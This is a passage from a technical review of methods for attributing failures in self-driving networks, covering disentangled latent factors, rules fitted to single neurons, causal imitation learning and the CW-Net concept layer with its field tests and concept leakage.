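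Another problem is that the tool makes its smallest changes to the coordinates that carry the most information. It moves each coordinate by 2σ in each direction. If the encoder estimates a coordinate precisely, σ might be 0.1, and the coordinate moves by only 0.2, even if it ranges from −2 to 2 across images. An unused coordinate has a σ close to 1 and moves by about 2.

Bairouk and colleagues also pass the changed coordinates to the steering network. For each coordinate, they average three differences in the steering command: between the original and the result of the increase, between the original and the result of the decrease, and between the two changed results. If the original command is 0 and the changes produce 0.6 and −0.6, the average, or impact score, is (0.6 + 0.6 + 1.2)/3 = 0.8.

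The impact scores ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 for the 10% of images with the largest steering errors, and from 0 to 0.5 for the 10% with the smallest. Coordinate 2 varied most among the images with large errors, and the researchers suggest it may reflect unexpected conditions or moving obstacles. Sharp bends are another possible explanation, since both the errors and the effect of each change could be larger there.

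A high impact score means that the steering depends on a coordinate, not that the coordinate's value was wrong. For the overwriting test, engineers would need the correct value of coordinate 2 in the failed scene, which nobody knows. They would also need separate coordinates for the presence of a light and its colour. The tool could at best label a coordinate "traffic light", which would not tell them whether it holds the light's presence or its colour.

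The decoder might offer a more direct check, which Bairouk and colleagues did not try. If a similar system ran a red light, engineers could rebuild the camera image from the 32 numbers it used at that moment. A rebuilt image with no traffic light would suggest that the system missed the signal, while one with a green light would suggest that it misread the signal. But decoders often blur small objects, so the light could be missing even if the 32 numbers encoded it. The decoder could also add a green light because the junctions in its training data usually had one.

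In this system, the latent factors get their meaning after training, from a network that learned its classes from human-labelled images. Bairouk and colleagues also propose using the impact scores to recognise unfamiliar situations, as the 2021 monitor was meant to do, and to choose new training examples, but they tested neither use.

### Rules for single neurons

Wang and colleagues at MIT had already tried to interpret the neurons of the steering network itself. They trained six kinds of small network, including a neural circuit policy, to follow a lane in VISTA, a simulator built from real driving data. The training set contained about 200,000 images with the matching steering and speed commands. An image network reduced each picture to 1,280 features, which passed through a layer of 20 neurons and then a layer of eight, which the researchers interpreted.

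A decision tree fitted to each neuron predicts the neuron's response from a few yes-or-no tests of the car's true situation. The tests could use six quantities: speed, heading, heading error relative to the lane, road curvature, and the distance from the lane centre sideways and lengthwise. Each path through the tree is a rule. One neuron in the neural circuit policy had only two rules, one for heading errors above 0.05 and one for all others. Another had four, which divided speeds at 7.45, 7.78 and 8.08.

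A car's true situation isn't known on the road, so the researchers trained a second tree to infer the rule from a neuron's response. The inferred rules were not very reliable. For the neural circuit policy, only about 60% of their conditions were true of the car at that moment.

They then measured how well the neurons had divided up the task, using three scores:

- Variance measures how much a neuron's response still varies while the same rule applies. Lower is better.
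- The mutual information gap works as it does for a VAE, but with neurons in place of coordinates and rules in place of known factors.
- Modularity compares how much a neuron reveals about its best-matching rule with how much it reveals about all the others.

The table also gives the average share of the route that each network drove without crashing.

| Network | Variance | Mutual information gap | Modularity | Share of route driven |
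|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.012 | 0.14 | 0.970 | 1.00 |
| GRU | 0.016 | 0.16 | 0.980 | 0.92 |
| LSTM | 0.017 | 0.20 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.015 | 0.16 | 0.977 | 0.42 |
| CfC | 0.019 | 0.14 | 0.968 | 0.99 |
| Neural circuit policy | 0.007 | 0.39 | 0.977 | 1.00 |

The neural circuit policy had the lowest variance and by far the largest gap. Three networks drove the whole route with gaps between 0.14 and 0.39, which again shows that we can infer little from good driving about how a network arranges its internal numbers.

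Modularity hardly distinguishes the networks, probably because a neuron can mix two rules and still score close to 1. The neural circuit policy had 33 rules in all. If we ignore the formula's correction for related rules, a neuron that was equally informative about two of them and uninformative about the other 31 would score 1 − 1/32, or about 0.97.

The mutual information gap has a different weakness. Its factors are rules that the researchers derived from the same neurons they were scoring, so a high gap shows that the neurons respond to different situations but does not show that they match the factors an engineer would choose. Wang and colleagues corrected for overlapping rules, such as "moving fast" and "moving slowly", which was an early solution to part of the problem that correlated factors cause for such scores.

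Networks with a larger gap also tended to have fewer and shorter rules, which earlier research had linked to explanations that people find easier to use. The rank correlation with rule length was 0.77. With only six networks, chance would produce a correlation this high about one time in 20, and the researchers calculated nine correlations for the driving task. However, the gap gave the most consistent results across their three tasks, which were driving, balancing a pendulum and controlling a simulated running robot.

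In one study, ten people saw a camera image and the rules that applied, and predicted which of two steering angles the network would choose. They were right 65% of the time with rules from the neural circuit policy and 60% with rules from other networks, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of that accuracy may have come from the image rather than the rules.

### Removing neurons one at a time

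In the simplest test, which was also the most useful for attribution, Wang and colleagues removed one neuron at a time from the neural circuit policy and ran the driving task again.

| Neuron removed | Quantities in its rules | Share of route driven |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | heading, heading error | 0.24 |
| 1 | heading error | 0.07 |
| 2 | heading, heading error | 0.09 |
| 3 | speed, sideways distance | 1.00 |
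| 4 | speed | 0.97 |
| 5 | sideways distance, speed, heading error | 0.29 |
| 6 | heading, speed, heading error, sideways distance | 0.03 |
| 7 | none found | 1.00 |

The researchers had suspected from the trees that neurons 3, 4 and 7 mattered little. Neurons 3 and 4 respond mainly to speed, which is not essential for staying in a lane, and the tree for neuron 7 had yielded no rule. Removing any of the three made almost no difference. The rules therefore helped predict the effect of removing neurons from a working controller, and the researchers could check the prediction by letting the car drive.

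Without neuron 1 the car soon crashed, which fits the idea that this neuron tracks heading error, but the car would also have crashed if the neuron had some other essential role. A stricter test, much closer to the overwriting test, would take a car that is pointing straight ahead and set the neuron to the value it usually has when the heading error is large. If the rule is right, the car should start to correct an error that isn't there.

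Wang and colleagues also applied their scores to a larger network with 128 neurons, but that network controlled the running robot. Two years later, Bairouk and colleagues used the same type of steering network but did not fit trees or repeat the removal test. They cited an earlier finding that single neurons specialise in driving straight or turning, which is weaker evidence than correctly predicting the effect of removing them.

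The trees could not have distinguished a missed traffic light from a misread one, because none of the six quantities people had chosen in advance described traffic lights. A neuron that responded only to red lights would have ended up without a rule, like neuron 7. Adding the light's presence and colour to the list would be easy in a simulator, but the settings would also need to change, because Wang and colleagues required every rule to cover at least 10% of the data. If red lights appeared in 5% of the images, no rule could single them out.

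Suppose engineers fixed this and fitted trees to the car with two numbers. In the version that stores p and s, the tree for p would split only on whether there is a light, and the tree for s only on whether there is a red light. In the version that stores u and v, the tree for u would split on both and give three values: 0 for no light, 0.71 for a light that isn't red and 1.41 for a red one. The response would never vary within a rule, so both versions would get a perfect variance score. The tree would be more informative than the score because it would show that u depends on both presence and colour. An engineer who read it would know that correcting u alone can't show whether the car had missed the light or misread it.

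## Choosing the causal factors when imitating drivers

A driving network can store the colour of the traffic light in a separate coordinate and still base its braking on something else. Most driving networks learn by imitation, training on recordings of a driver to predict the driver's next action from the sensor data. Training rewards using anything that improves the prediction, whether or not the driver was responding to it. Since 2019 several groups have tried to restrict networks to the factors that caused the driver's actions.

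### The brake light on the dashboard

The standard example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two identical networks learn from the same recordings, which show the windscreen and the dashboard, but the dashboard is masked for the second network. The dashboard has an indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. The first network learns to brake when the indicator is on, and it drives badly. The second has to use the view of the road, and it drives well. Mistaking something that merely accompanies the driver's action for its cause is called causal confusion.

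The wrong rule can still score well on recorded driving. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes five times for 20 frames each. The rule "brake if the indicator is on" gets the first frame of each braking wrong, when the driver has just decided to brake but the indicator is still off. It also gets the first frame after each braking wrong, when the indicator is still on. That makes ten errors, so the rule is right 99% of the time. But a car that follows it starts with the indicator off and so never brakes.

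Testing the network on recordings it has not seen won't reveal the problem, because a human operated the brake in those too. The rule fails only when the network's own actions control the indicator.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five simple control tasks and games by adding the previous action to the input. In the video game Pong, the network with this extra information predicted the expert's moves better on new recordings but scored fewer points when it played. They also cite a driving comparison that Dequan Wang and four co-authors made in the game GTA V:

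| Network's input | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's past positions | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without them | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted better but drove worse on all three measures, although the collision counts varied a lot between runs.

### Trying out sets of factors

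To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues start from a disentangled representation with n factors. Each factor either influences the expert or doesn't, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They train a single network to cope with all of them by hiding a random set of factors at each training step and telling the network which ones are hidden. The search then takes place in the environment:

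1. The algorithm picks a set of factors, hides the rest and lets the network perform the task.
2. It records the total reward for the run.
3. It fits a linear regression that gives each factor a weight, according to whether runs that used the factor earned more or less.
4. It favours factors with high weights in the next run, and finally keeps the most probable set.

If runs that used the brake indicator scored 20 points lower on average, its weight would be about −20 and the algorithm would soon drop it. In a second version, the expert says what to do in the situations where the candidate policies disagree most.

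In two tasks, driving a car up a hill and making a one-legged robot hop, the first version found the correct set within tens of runs. The researchers could check this because they had added the misleading factor themselves. For the games, they first had to compress the images into 30 or 50 coordinates with a β-VAE. The search then restored most of the lost performance, but asking the expert did not work for the games.

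They also tested whether the factors had to be separate. In the hill task, they applied a fixed random rotation to the three input numbers, much like the change from p and s to u and v in the two-number car. The average reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. If each coordinate mixes a cause with a misleading factor, the algorithm can't drop the misleading factor without losing part of the cause.

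It would be safer to find the causes from recordings alone, without letting bad policies drive, but De Haan and colleagues explain why the usual statistical tests fail here. In the hill task, the two true causes shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the expert's action, and the misleading factor shared 0.65. Once the previous state and action were known, all three shared less than 0.03 bits, and the misleading factor shared the most. The car's current position follows from its previous position and speed, so once those are known, it adds almost no information about the expert's action, even though the expert is reacting to it.

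Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, change the state in which a demonstration starts, so their method needs neither trial runs for reward nor expert queries. Under their assumptions, the method never hides a true cause, though it may keep some misleading factors. They tested it on balancing a pole and moving a robot arm.

### Feedback or a hidden cause?

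Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute that this is a causal problem. They point out that the network's input in de Haan and colleagues' experiments includes every relevant variable, so plain imitation would learn the right rule from unlimited recordings that covered every situation. Those recordings would include enough cases in which the indicator and the hazard don't coincide. They attribute the errors to limited data or a network that can't represent the expert's rule, and argue that feedback makes them worse. When the network brakes by mistake, its next input shows that the car has just braked, so it brakes again and ends up in situations the human driver never recorded. In the worst case, the number of errors grows with the square of the length of the drive.

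Their remedy is to use a simulator to find which situations the network gets into, and to give those situations more weight in training. They found that plain imitation already did very well on common benchmarks, so those benchmarks were too easy to settle the dispute.

The papers agree that a hidden cause would be a different problem. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the dashboard example as such a case, in which a road hazard makes the driver brake and the braking turns on the indicator. If the recordings don't show the hazard, more recordings won't help. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which two imitators scored 0.721 and 0.688, against 0.750 for the expert, when conditions matched the demonstrations. Their rules were wrong because of a hidden cause, and reweighting the recordings could not fix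 them, but the gap in scores was about as small as the noise in a typical evaluation.

Whether a cause is hidden can depend on the encoder. Suppose the human driver stopped for a red light that the encoder doesn't record, but the encoder does record the car ahead, which stopped for the same light. The network will learn to stop behind other cars, and it will run the light when the road ahead is empty.

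### Two variables out of 128

Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, applied the idea to driving in the CARLA simulator. They wanted to prevent two failures of imitation: collisions, and "inertia", in which a car stops and never sets off again. Their Causal Imitative Model (CIM) takes its route from an existing imitation model and computes the speed separately.

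The input for predicting speed is a 64-by-64-pixel map of nearby vehicles, seen from above. A β-VAE with β = 6 compresses it into 128 latent variables. CIM then tests each one for Granger causality. A variable passes if its past values improve the prediction of the car's future speed beyond what all the other information allows. Only two of the 128 passed. A small network predicts the next speed from the last three values of each, and a controller brakes or accelerates to match it.

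Samsami and colleagues changed each variable while holding the others fixed and looked at the decoded images. One variable moved the vehicles in front and behind, and the other changed the number of vehicles in front. They acknowledge that neither matches a single factor cleanly, but both relate to the traffic ahead, which is a sensible basis for choosing a speed.

They ran 100 tasks in Town01, where they had collected the training data, and 100 in Town02. The table gives the percentage of tasks that failed.

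| Model | Town01: inertia | Town01: collision | Town02: inertia | Town02: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing imitation model alone | 40 | 25 | 30 | 44 |
| CIM | 6 | 14 | 7 | 31 |
| CIM using all 128 variables | 4 | 18 | 4 | 38 |
| CIM with an ordinary VAE (β = 1) | 77 | 4 | 68 | 12 |

CIM did far better than the model it was built on, but selecting the causes contributed little. Using all 128 variables raised the total failure rate by only two percentage points in Town01 and four in Town02, which could easily be chance. Selection seemed to help more when the researchers adapted the speed predictor to Town03 with only 100 samples. CIM then failed on 29% of tasks, against 38% with all the variables. But any predictor with two inputs has less to relearn than one with 128, whether or not the two are causes.

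When an ordinary VAE replaced the β-VAE, the car mostly stood still, which also explains its few collisions. Samsami and colleagues conclude that disentanglement is vital, but this version still used the selection step. With information spread over many coordinates, the few that passed the test may have carried too little of it about the traffic. A car using an ordinary VAE with all 128 variables might have driven well. Without that fourth version, the experiment can't show whether disentanglement is necessary for good driving or only for selection.

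The Granger test identifies true causes only if the data include everything that influences the speed. Samsami and colleagues state this assumption, but they left the state of traffic lights out of the input. They explain that in their busy towns there was usually another car in front near a light, so adding the light would have made little difference to the results. However, it would greatly affect the diagnosis. If a red light stops both cars, the car ahead usually slows first, so its past position predicts our car's speed and is wrongly counted as a cause.

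### Adjusting for the context

In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to subtract the influence of misleading context from an existing end-to-end model, VAD, rather than select the right factors. VAD represents objects, map elements, other road users and the car itself as short vectors. In one of the paper's examples, a network that sees other cars brake mostly at intersections may learn to slow down at every intersection, even an empty one, and to react too slowly when a car brakes elsewhere.

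Their approach is based on backdoor adjustment, a standard formula for removing the influence of a common cause. Let S be what the network sees, Y the driver's action and Z a context that affects both. Then

P(Y | do(S = s)) = Σ_z P(Y | S = s, Z = z) P(Z = z).

The left side is the probability of the action if someone set S to s by intervention. The right side is the average of the action's probability in each context, weighted by how common each context is overall.

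For example, let S mean that the car ahead is braking and Y that our driver brakes. Suppose 20% of the recorded frames are from intersections. The car ahead is braking in 80% of those and in 10% of the others. When it brakes, our driver brakes 90% of the time at intersections and 60% of the time elsewhere. Two thirds of the frames with a braking car are from intersections, so the plain average is ⅔ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 0.6 = 0.80. The adjusted figure is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66. The plain average is higher because the car ahead brakes mostly at intersections, where our driver is also more likely to brake.

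The formula works only if Z is known and accounts for every misleading connection between S and Y. The adjusted figure is also an average effect, which is not always the best guide to driving. A planner should use 0.9 instead of the average when its inputs show that the car is at an intersection.

Nobody has a list of the contexts that mislead VAD, so Tang and colleagues build a substitute. They run a trained VAD over the training data once, collect its vectors and group similar ones into clusters. The cluster centres, or prototypes, form a fixed dictionary with ten entries for objects, three for map elements and six for other road users. They then train a new network from scratch. At several points, it estimates the part of a vector or classification score that the prototypes can predict and subtracts some of it, with the amount learned during training.

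On nuScenes, a collection of real driving recordings, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's fell from 0.74 to 0.54 metres, and the collision rate fell from 0.44% to 0.11%. On turns, which are rare in the data, the distance fell from 1.07 to 0.69 metres. Without further training, CausalVAD also outperformed the small version of VAD on two other benchmarks. It scored 87.2 compared with 80.5 on NAVSIM, where other traffic doesn't react to the car. In Bench2Drive, a simulator where the car drives the planned route, it completed 19.4% of the routes successfully, compared with 14.2% for VAD. The best model in that comparison completed 48.6%.

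### Are the prototypes the real confounders?

The prototypes come from clustering, which finds vectors that are common and similar to one another, whether or not they mislead the network. Tang and colleagues chose ten object prototypes because nuScenes has ten object classes, so a cluster could represent pedestrians. Halving the dictionary to five, two and three entries still gave an average distance of 0.58 metres, which suggests that the exact prototypes matter little. Replacing them with random vectors would be a good test of whether they matter at all.

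The subtraction also differs from the backdoor adjustment formula, which gives each context a fixed weight whatever the car sees. In CausalVAD, the weights depend on how closely the current vector resembles each prototype. CausalVAD keeps VAD's training objective, so training still rewards the model for using misleading context that helps to predict the driver. In their supplement, Tang and colleagues describe the method as an approximation that is not proven to identify causes.

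One experiment tested whether CausalVAD relies less than the VAD baseline on the car's own speed, a common shortcut. When the speed input was set to zero, the average distance rose to 6.94 metres for VAD and 4.80 for CausalVAD, each about nine times its normal value. When the speed was halved, both rose about fivefold. CausalVAD was much steadier than VAD only at an unrealistic 100 metres per second. The supplement says that the baseline had no speed input, so it is unclear how the false speed reached the planner. Speed is also a real cause of where a car will be in three seconds, so a good planner should react to it.

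Tang and colleagues also added noise to the map vectors. At the highest noise level, the average distance rose to 2.35 metres for VAD but only 0.86 for CausalVAD. They take this as proof that they have cut the misleading links. But the noise also destroys true information about the lanes, and a planner that ignored the map would also be steady under noise.

The nuScenes results are weak evidence in any case. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that the car is driving straight ahead in 73.9% of the data. A small network that used no camera images, only the car's own motion and the navigation command, achieved an average distance of 0.35 metres, about as good as the best version of VAD. When VAD was given blank images, its object detection collapsed but its planning hardly changed.

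### Separating intention from style

*CausalDrive* (Wei, Wu et al., 2026) divides the driver's path into two factors. The nominal intention is the path the car would take if there were no other road users. The driving style is how the driver departs from that path to follow, yield or overtake. A driver who starts a left turn and one who swerves left to overtake may trace the same path for a few seconds, and a network that imitates only the path can't tell them apart.

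Wei and colleagues compute the nominal path with a rule-based program, which selects a lane that fits the navigation command, follows its centreline and sets the speed from the car's current speed, speed limits, traffic rules and curvature. One network learns to predict this path, and a second learns the difference between it and what the human driver did. If the nominal path covers 40 metres in four seconds, but the driver covered only 22 behind a slow lorry, the second network has to learn the 18-metre shortfall. The second network proposes several corrections, and a ranker trained on the benchmark's own scores picks one.

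CausalDrive scored 91.2 out of 100 on the first version of NAVSIM, level with the best earlier method, and 89.5 on the second, against 87.5. Removing parts of the system on the first version gave these scores:

| System | Overall score | Time-to-collision score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that imitates the whole path | 88.1 | 94.7 |
| Nominal path only | 78.7 | 70.7 |
| Nominal path and style | 89.9 | 95.7 |
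| With the ranker | 91.2 | 95.9 |

The nominal path alone gets too close to other vehicles, as expected if it ignores them. The split accounts for 1.8 points of the total gain and the ranker for 1.3. In scenes from the second version where the human driver departed most from the nominal path, CausalDrive scored 8.6 points more than the better of two earlier methods. But Wei and colleagues selected those scenes using their own nominal path, which favours a system built around it.

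Wei and colleagues call the split a modelling assumption and don't test it in their experiments. For example, the current state of a traffic light is not part of the navigation command, a fixed map or the other road users. Unless the rules for the nominal speed include it, the driver's stop at a red light ends up in the "style" part. The benchmark would hardly reveal this mistake, because a baseline that plans from the car's own motion scored 99.6 for obeying traffic lights, close to CausalDrive's 99.9.

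### What better driving can prove

Under some conditions, good driving implies knowledge of causes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent that performs nearly as well as possible under a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. The changes have to include interventions on the variables in question. A second town or a new benchmark changes many things at once and leaves most combinations untested, and none of these driving systems is close to optimal. The theorem also doesn't establish that the causal model is encoded in the coordinates an engineer selected.

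*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) adds that standard driving scores can't distinguish causal reasoning from shortcuts, and that methods for disentangling causal factors still struggle in complex scenes. This may be acceptable when the goal is to prevent failures, because a car that gets stuck less often is an improvement even if the explanation is wrong, and the gaps between nominal and actual paths in CausalDrive are a practical way to find recordings worth training on.

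Attributing a single failure is harder, because these methods establish which factors matter over many drives. Suppose CIM drives through a red light on an empty road because the light was never in the input. This is a missed signal. But CIM's two variables correctly record that there is no car ahead, so overwriting them with their correct values changes nothing. An engineer following the overwriting test would therefore mistake the failure for a misused reading and look for a fault in the speed predictor.

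In CausalVAD, the subtraction could itself cause a failure. A pedestrian crossing makes a traffic light more likely, and that context is useful when the light is dim. If the network subtracts it, the remaining evidence may be too weak to detect the light. An engineer could check this by restoring the subtracted part and running the scene again. If the car then brakes, the subtraction contributed to the failure.

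CausalDrive gives engineers the most evidence for tracing a failure, because they can log the nominal path, the proposed corrections and the ranker's choice separately. If one of the proposals would have stopped at the red light, the ranker chose badly. If none would have, the fault is earlier, in either the network that proposes corrections or the fused camera and lidar features it shares with the rest of the system. Engineers can't tell from the log whether those features lacked information about the light or the network failed to use it.

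## Named concepts in the planner of a real car

Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional inserted a layer of named concepts between a planner's features and its choice of path, and ran the planner in a full-size car. CausalDrive's log has a gap between those two stages. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) call the result a concept-wrapper network, or CW-Net. *Nature* published a later version of the paper on 2 September 2026.

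### How a path gets its score

CW-Net builds on the concept-bottleneck model, which *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes as a network trained on triples (x, c, y), where x is the input, c lists which of a fixed set of concepts are present, and y is the correct output. The network first estimates the concepts, ĉ = h(x), and then computes the output from ĉ alone.

People choose the concepts before training and label examples of them, whereas Bairouk and colleagues had to work out what each coordinate meant afterwards. The labels also prevent the coordinates from being rotated mixtures of the concepts, which methods without labels cannot prevent.

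The planner in the test car chooses among possible trajectories. It originally turned the scene into latent features, and a final reward layer turned those features into a score for each trajectory. Kenny and colleagues replaced the reward layer with two parts. A classifier uses the features to estimate concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". A new reward layer then scores the trajectories from those estimates. The estimates must differ between trajectories, because two trajectories with identical estimates would get the same score.

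As an invented example, suppose there are two concepts, "moving along the lane" (m) and "approaching stopped vehicle" (a), and a trajectory's reward is 2m − 5a. On an empty road, the trajectory that continues might have m = 0.9 and a = 0.1, for a reward of 1.3. The one that stops might have m = 0.1 and a = 0, for a reward of 0.2, so the car continues. If the classifier wrongly raises a to 0.8 for the first trajectory, the reward for continuing falls to −2.2 and the car stops. An engineer can see the cause in the estimates and check it by setting a back to 0.1 and recomputing the rewards.

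The classifier learned from 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The researchers designed CW-Net to imitate the decisions of existing planners, so that adding the concepts would not make the car drive worse. Momchil Tomov of Motional, a senior author of the paper, says its driving performance differs from that of leading planners by less than 1%. But in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) says that the test car ran an earlier, experimental planner with "notable gaps". Those gaps produced some of the most informative stops.

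### The pick-up zone

Centrum.cz's *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu*, a Czech news report, describes a test on a private track in which a car with a safety driver at the wheel kept stopping near a passenger pickup zone. The display of concepts showed a raised score for "close to another vehicle", which suggested that the car was reacting to parked cars nearby rather than to the zone, the more obvious explanation. When the driver changed the car's position relative to the parked cars, the score fell and the car drove on.

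If the car really was close to the parked vehicles but had room to pass, the score was correct and the planner gave it too much weight. If the score was too high for the actual distance, the car had misread the scene. Engineers can't tell which happened from the score alone, because "close" has no natural boundary. They would have to compare the measured distance with the distances that counted as close in the training labels.

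Moving the car probably changed more than its distance from the parked vehicles. The move may also have changed the paths available to the car and its position relative to the zone. A better test would keep the car where it was and remove the parked vehicles.

Kenny and colleagues also note that this test used a parallel variant of CW-Net. If the variant computes the concepts alongside the planner's own reward, as its name implies, the score for "close to another vehicle" did not affect whether the car stopped. In that case, the score was a useful clue to the cause, much like the rain alarm in Ramakrishna and colleagues' monitor, and the evidence that the parked cars caused the stop comes mostly from moving the car.

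### The cone

In another test the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The researchers removed it, and the car stopped in the same place again. The display showed a high score for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. Tomov says the planner was "hallucinating" one because of its training data.

None of the three causes quite fits, because a signal must exist to be missed, misread or misused, and here the planner responded to something that was not there. The closest is a misread signal, if the planner represented some other feature of the place, such as a kerb or a marking, as a stopped vehicle. That feature can't have been the cone, at least on the runs after it was removed. Classifying unnecessary stops as well as dangerous ones therefore requires a fourth cause, phantom signals.

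The phantom vehicle could also have arisen at several points. The perception system may have reported a vehicle that did not exist. Or it may have reported an empty road, and the planner's network then produced features resembling those of scenes with a stopped vehicle. Tomov's account points to the planner. A third possibility is that the features were fine and the new concept classifier misclassified them, in which case the researchers introduced the fault when they replaced the reward layer. They could check this by running the original planner on the same recording. If it also planned a stop, the fault was probably there before CW-Net.

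Removing the cone proved that the car would stop without it, but not that the "stopped vehicle" score caused the stop. The score probably did, since CW-Net's reward layer uses it. Confirming this would still require the test from the small example, in which the engineer lowers that score, leaves the others unchanged and checks whether the planner now ranks continuing above stopping.

### The cyclist

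The stop for a cyclist is the most important of the three because the car appeared to do everything right. It stopped every time it approached the cyclist, and the driver assumed the cyclist was the reason. But the score for "close to cyclist" stayed low. The driver became more careful around the cyclist before anyone knew the full cause.

Later analysis found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not configured to use cyclists as input, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*. The planner chose trajectories that would have caused a collision, and a separate backup system braked when the car got too close.

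The failure was a missed signal in the planner, whose representation contained no trace of the cyclist, but a misused reading by the car as a whole, because the perception system had recorded the cyclist. MIT News writes that the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist, while Tomov writes that the car was detecting the cyclist properly. Both can be right, because MIT News is describing the planner and Tomov is describing the whole car.

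The label affects the repair. An engineer who labels this case a "missed signal" might buy better sensors or collect more pictures of cyclists, but neither would help, because the car already had the information. The planner needed to be connected to that information and then trained to use it. For a modular system, it would therefore be safer to record where a signal was last present and where it was first absent than to force each case into one category.

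The low score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because bicycles were among the concepts that CW-Net recognised poorly, according to Centrum.cz. A poor classifier may give a low score even when the planner has registered a cyclist. But if the planner never received cyclists as input, the classifier could only infer them from the rest of the scene and would probably be inaccurate. Low accuracy on a single concept could therefore be a sign that the planner lacks the information, as long as engineers check the planner's inputs before blaming the classifier.

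An attribution method that starts from crashes or traffic violations would have missed this case, because the backup system hid the planner's failure. Only the mismatch between the score and the stop revealed it. Kenny and colleagues mention a fourth situation that they left out of the paper, so the three stops are a selection and can't be used to estimate how often the display helps.

### What "faithful" means

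An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the system reached its decision. If a car stopped because of a phantom vehicle, and a separate language model trained to describe driving wrote that the car stopped for a cone, the explanation would be plausible but unfaithful. In CW-Net's main version, the reward layer uses the same concept estimates that the driver sees. Kenny told MIT News that this makes the system "causally faithful" and provides "certain guarantees around the explanations".

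The design guarantees that the planner's choice depends on the scene only through the estimates, so if all the estimates are the same in two situations, the reward layer must give the same rewards. NHTSA could not assume that a Tesla's driving decisions depended only on what its display showed.

The guarantee does not extend to the rest of the car. In the cyclist test, a backup system outside CW-Net braked the car, and no concept triggered the braking. The display was useful there because the concepts it showed did not account for the stop. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a given concept triggered it, but a driver who took that literally in this test would have blamed the concept with the highest score.

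A faithful display can also show a wrong estimate. If the planner acts on a phantom vehicle, the display should show a vehicle. At the cone, the display was useful because the estimate was wrong. To trace a failure to its cause, engineers need to compare the estimates with what was on the road, which a driver can often do by looking through the windscreen.

An estimate may not measure exactly what its name describes. The estimate named "approaching stopped vehicle" is a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes that number towards the human labels, but it also rewards the network for choosing good trajectories, so the number can carry other information that helps with the choice.

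### When a score says more than its name

This extra information is called concept leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* describes it as a form of shortcut learning in which the predicted values encode more than the probability that a concept is present. A score of 0.8 therefore may not mean an 80% chance of a stopped vehicle.

Suppose a car is approaching a stopped vehicle at a junction and has room to go round it. The classifier gives "approaching stopped vehicle" a score of 0.95 if the traffic light is red and 0.80 if it is green. Both scores are above 0.5, so the concept counts as correctly recognised in both cases. The reward layer has learned to stop the car only if the score is above 0.9. The car therefore stops if the light is red and goes round the vehicle if it is green, even though none of the concepts represents the light.

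One night the light is red but dim, and the encoder misses it. The score for the vehicle ahead is 0.80, and the car goes round the stopped vehicle and through the junction. An engineer overwrites the score with 1, the correct value for a vehicle that is certainly there, and the car stops. The engineer concludes that low confidence in the vehicle detection caused the failure. The true cause was the missed traffic light, so the overwriting test gave the wrong answer even though every concept had a name and perfect accuracy. Leakage is, in effect, entanglement inside a layer that was meant to be disentangled.

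*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes two kinds of score to measure leakage. The concepts-task score measures how much more information the learned concepts contain about the task than the true concepts would. In the example, there is always a stopped vehicle, so the true concept provides no information about whether to stop or go round it. If the light is red half the time, the learned concept provides one bit of information about that choice, all of it leakage. The interconcept score measures how much extra information each learned concept contains about the other concepts. It would be high if, for example, the score for "close to cyclist" also rose whenever a pedestrian was near.

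The paper uses toy data and simple pictures to compare pairs of concept-bottleneck models that have similar accuracy but leak different amounts. A model can therefore be accurate and still leak. Engineers could compute the same leakage scores for CW-Net, since its data already have concept labels.

There is some reason to suspect leakage in CW-Net. The 2024 preprint reports a mean accuracy of only 54% for CW-Net's concepts, yet Motional says that the system drives almost as well as leading planners. That would be surprising if the reward layer received information about the scene only through these concepts. However, the accuracy figure and Motional's claim may describe different versions of the system.

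Leakage is one explanation, but there are at least two others. First, accuracy depends only on whether a score is on the correct side of a threshold, whereas the reward layer uses the score itself. If every score for "approaching stopped vehicle" were 0.3 too high, accuracy might collapse, but a reward such as 2m − 5a would fall by 1.5 for every trajectory and the car would choose the same one. Second, most of the proposed trajectories may be sensible, in which case the choice between them would rarely matter much on a benchmark.

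Engineers could test for leakage by rounding every score to 0 or 1 and having the planner choose a trajectory again. The planner would probably drive worse, but partly because rounding also discards legitimate information about distances and probabilities. Ten rounded concepts have only 1,024 combinations, so many trajectories would tie. A more specific test would keep the stopped vehicle where it is, change only the traffic light, and check whether the vehicle's score changes. In the example, it would drop from 0.95 to 0.80, showing that the score also depends on the light.

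### Low precision and broad concepts

Besides the mean accuracy of 54%, the preprint reports a mean precision of 23% (the share of positive classifications that were right) and a mean recall of 77% (the share of real cases that the classifier found). According to The Rundown, the supplement to the *Nature* version also shows errors in concept classification.

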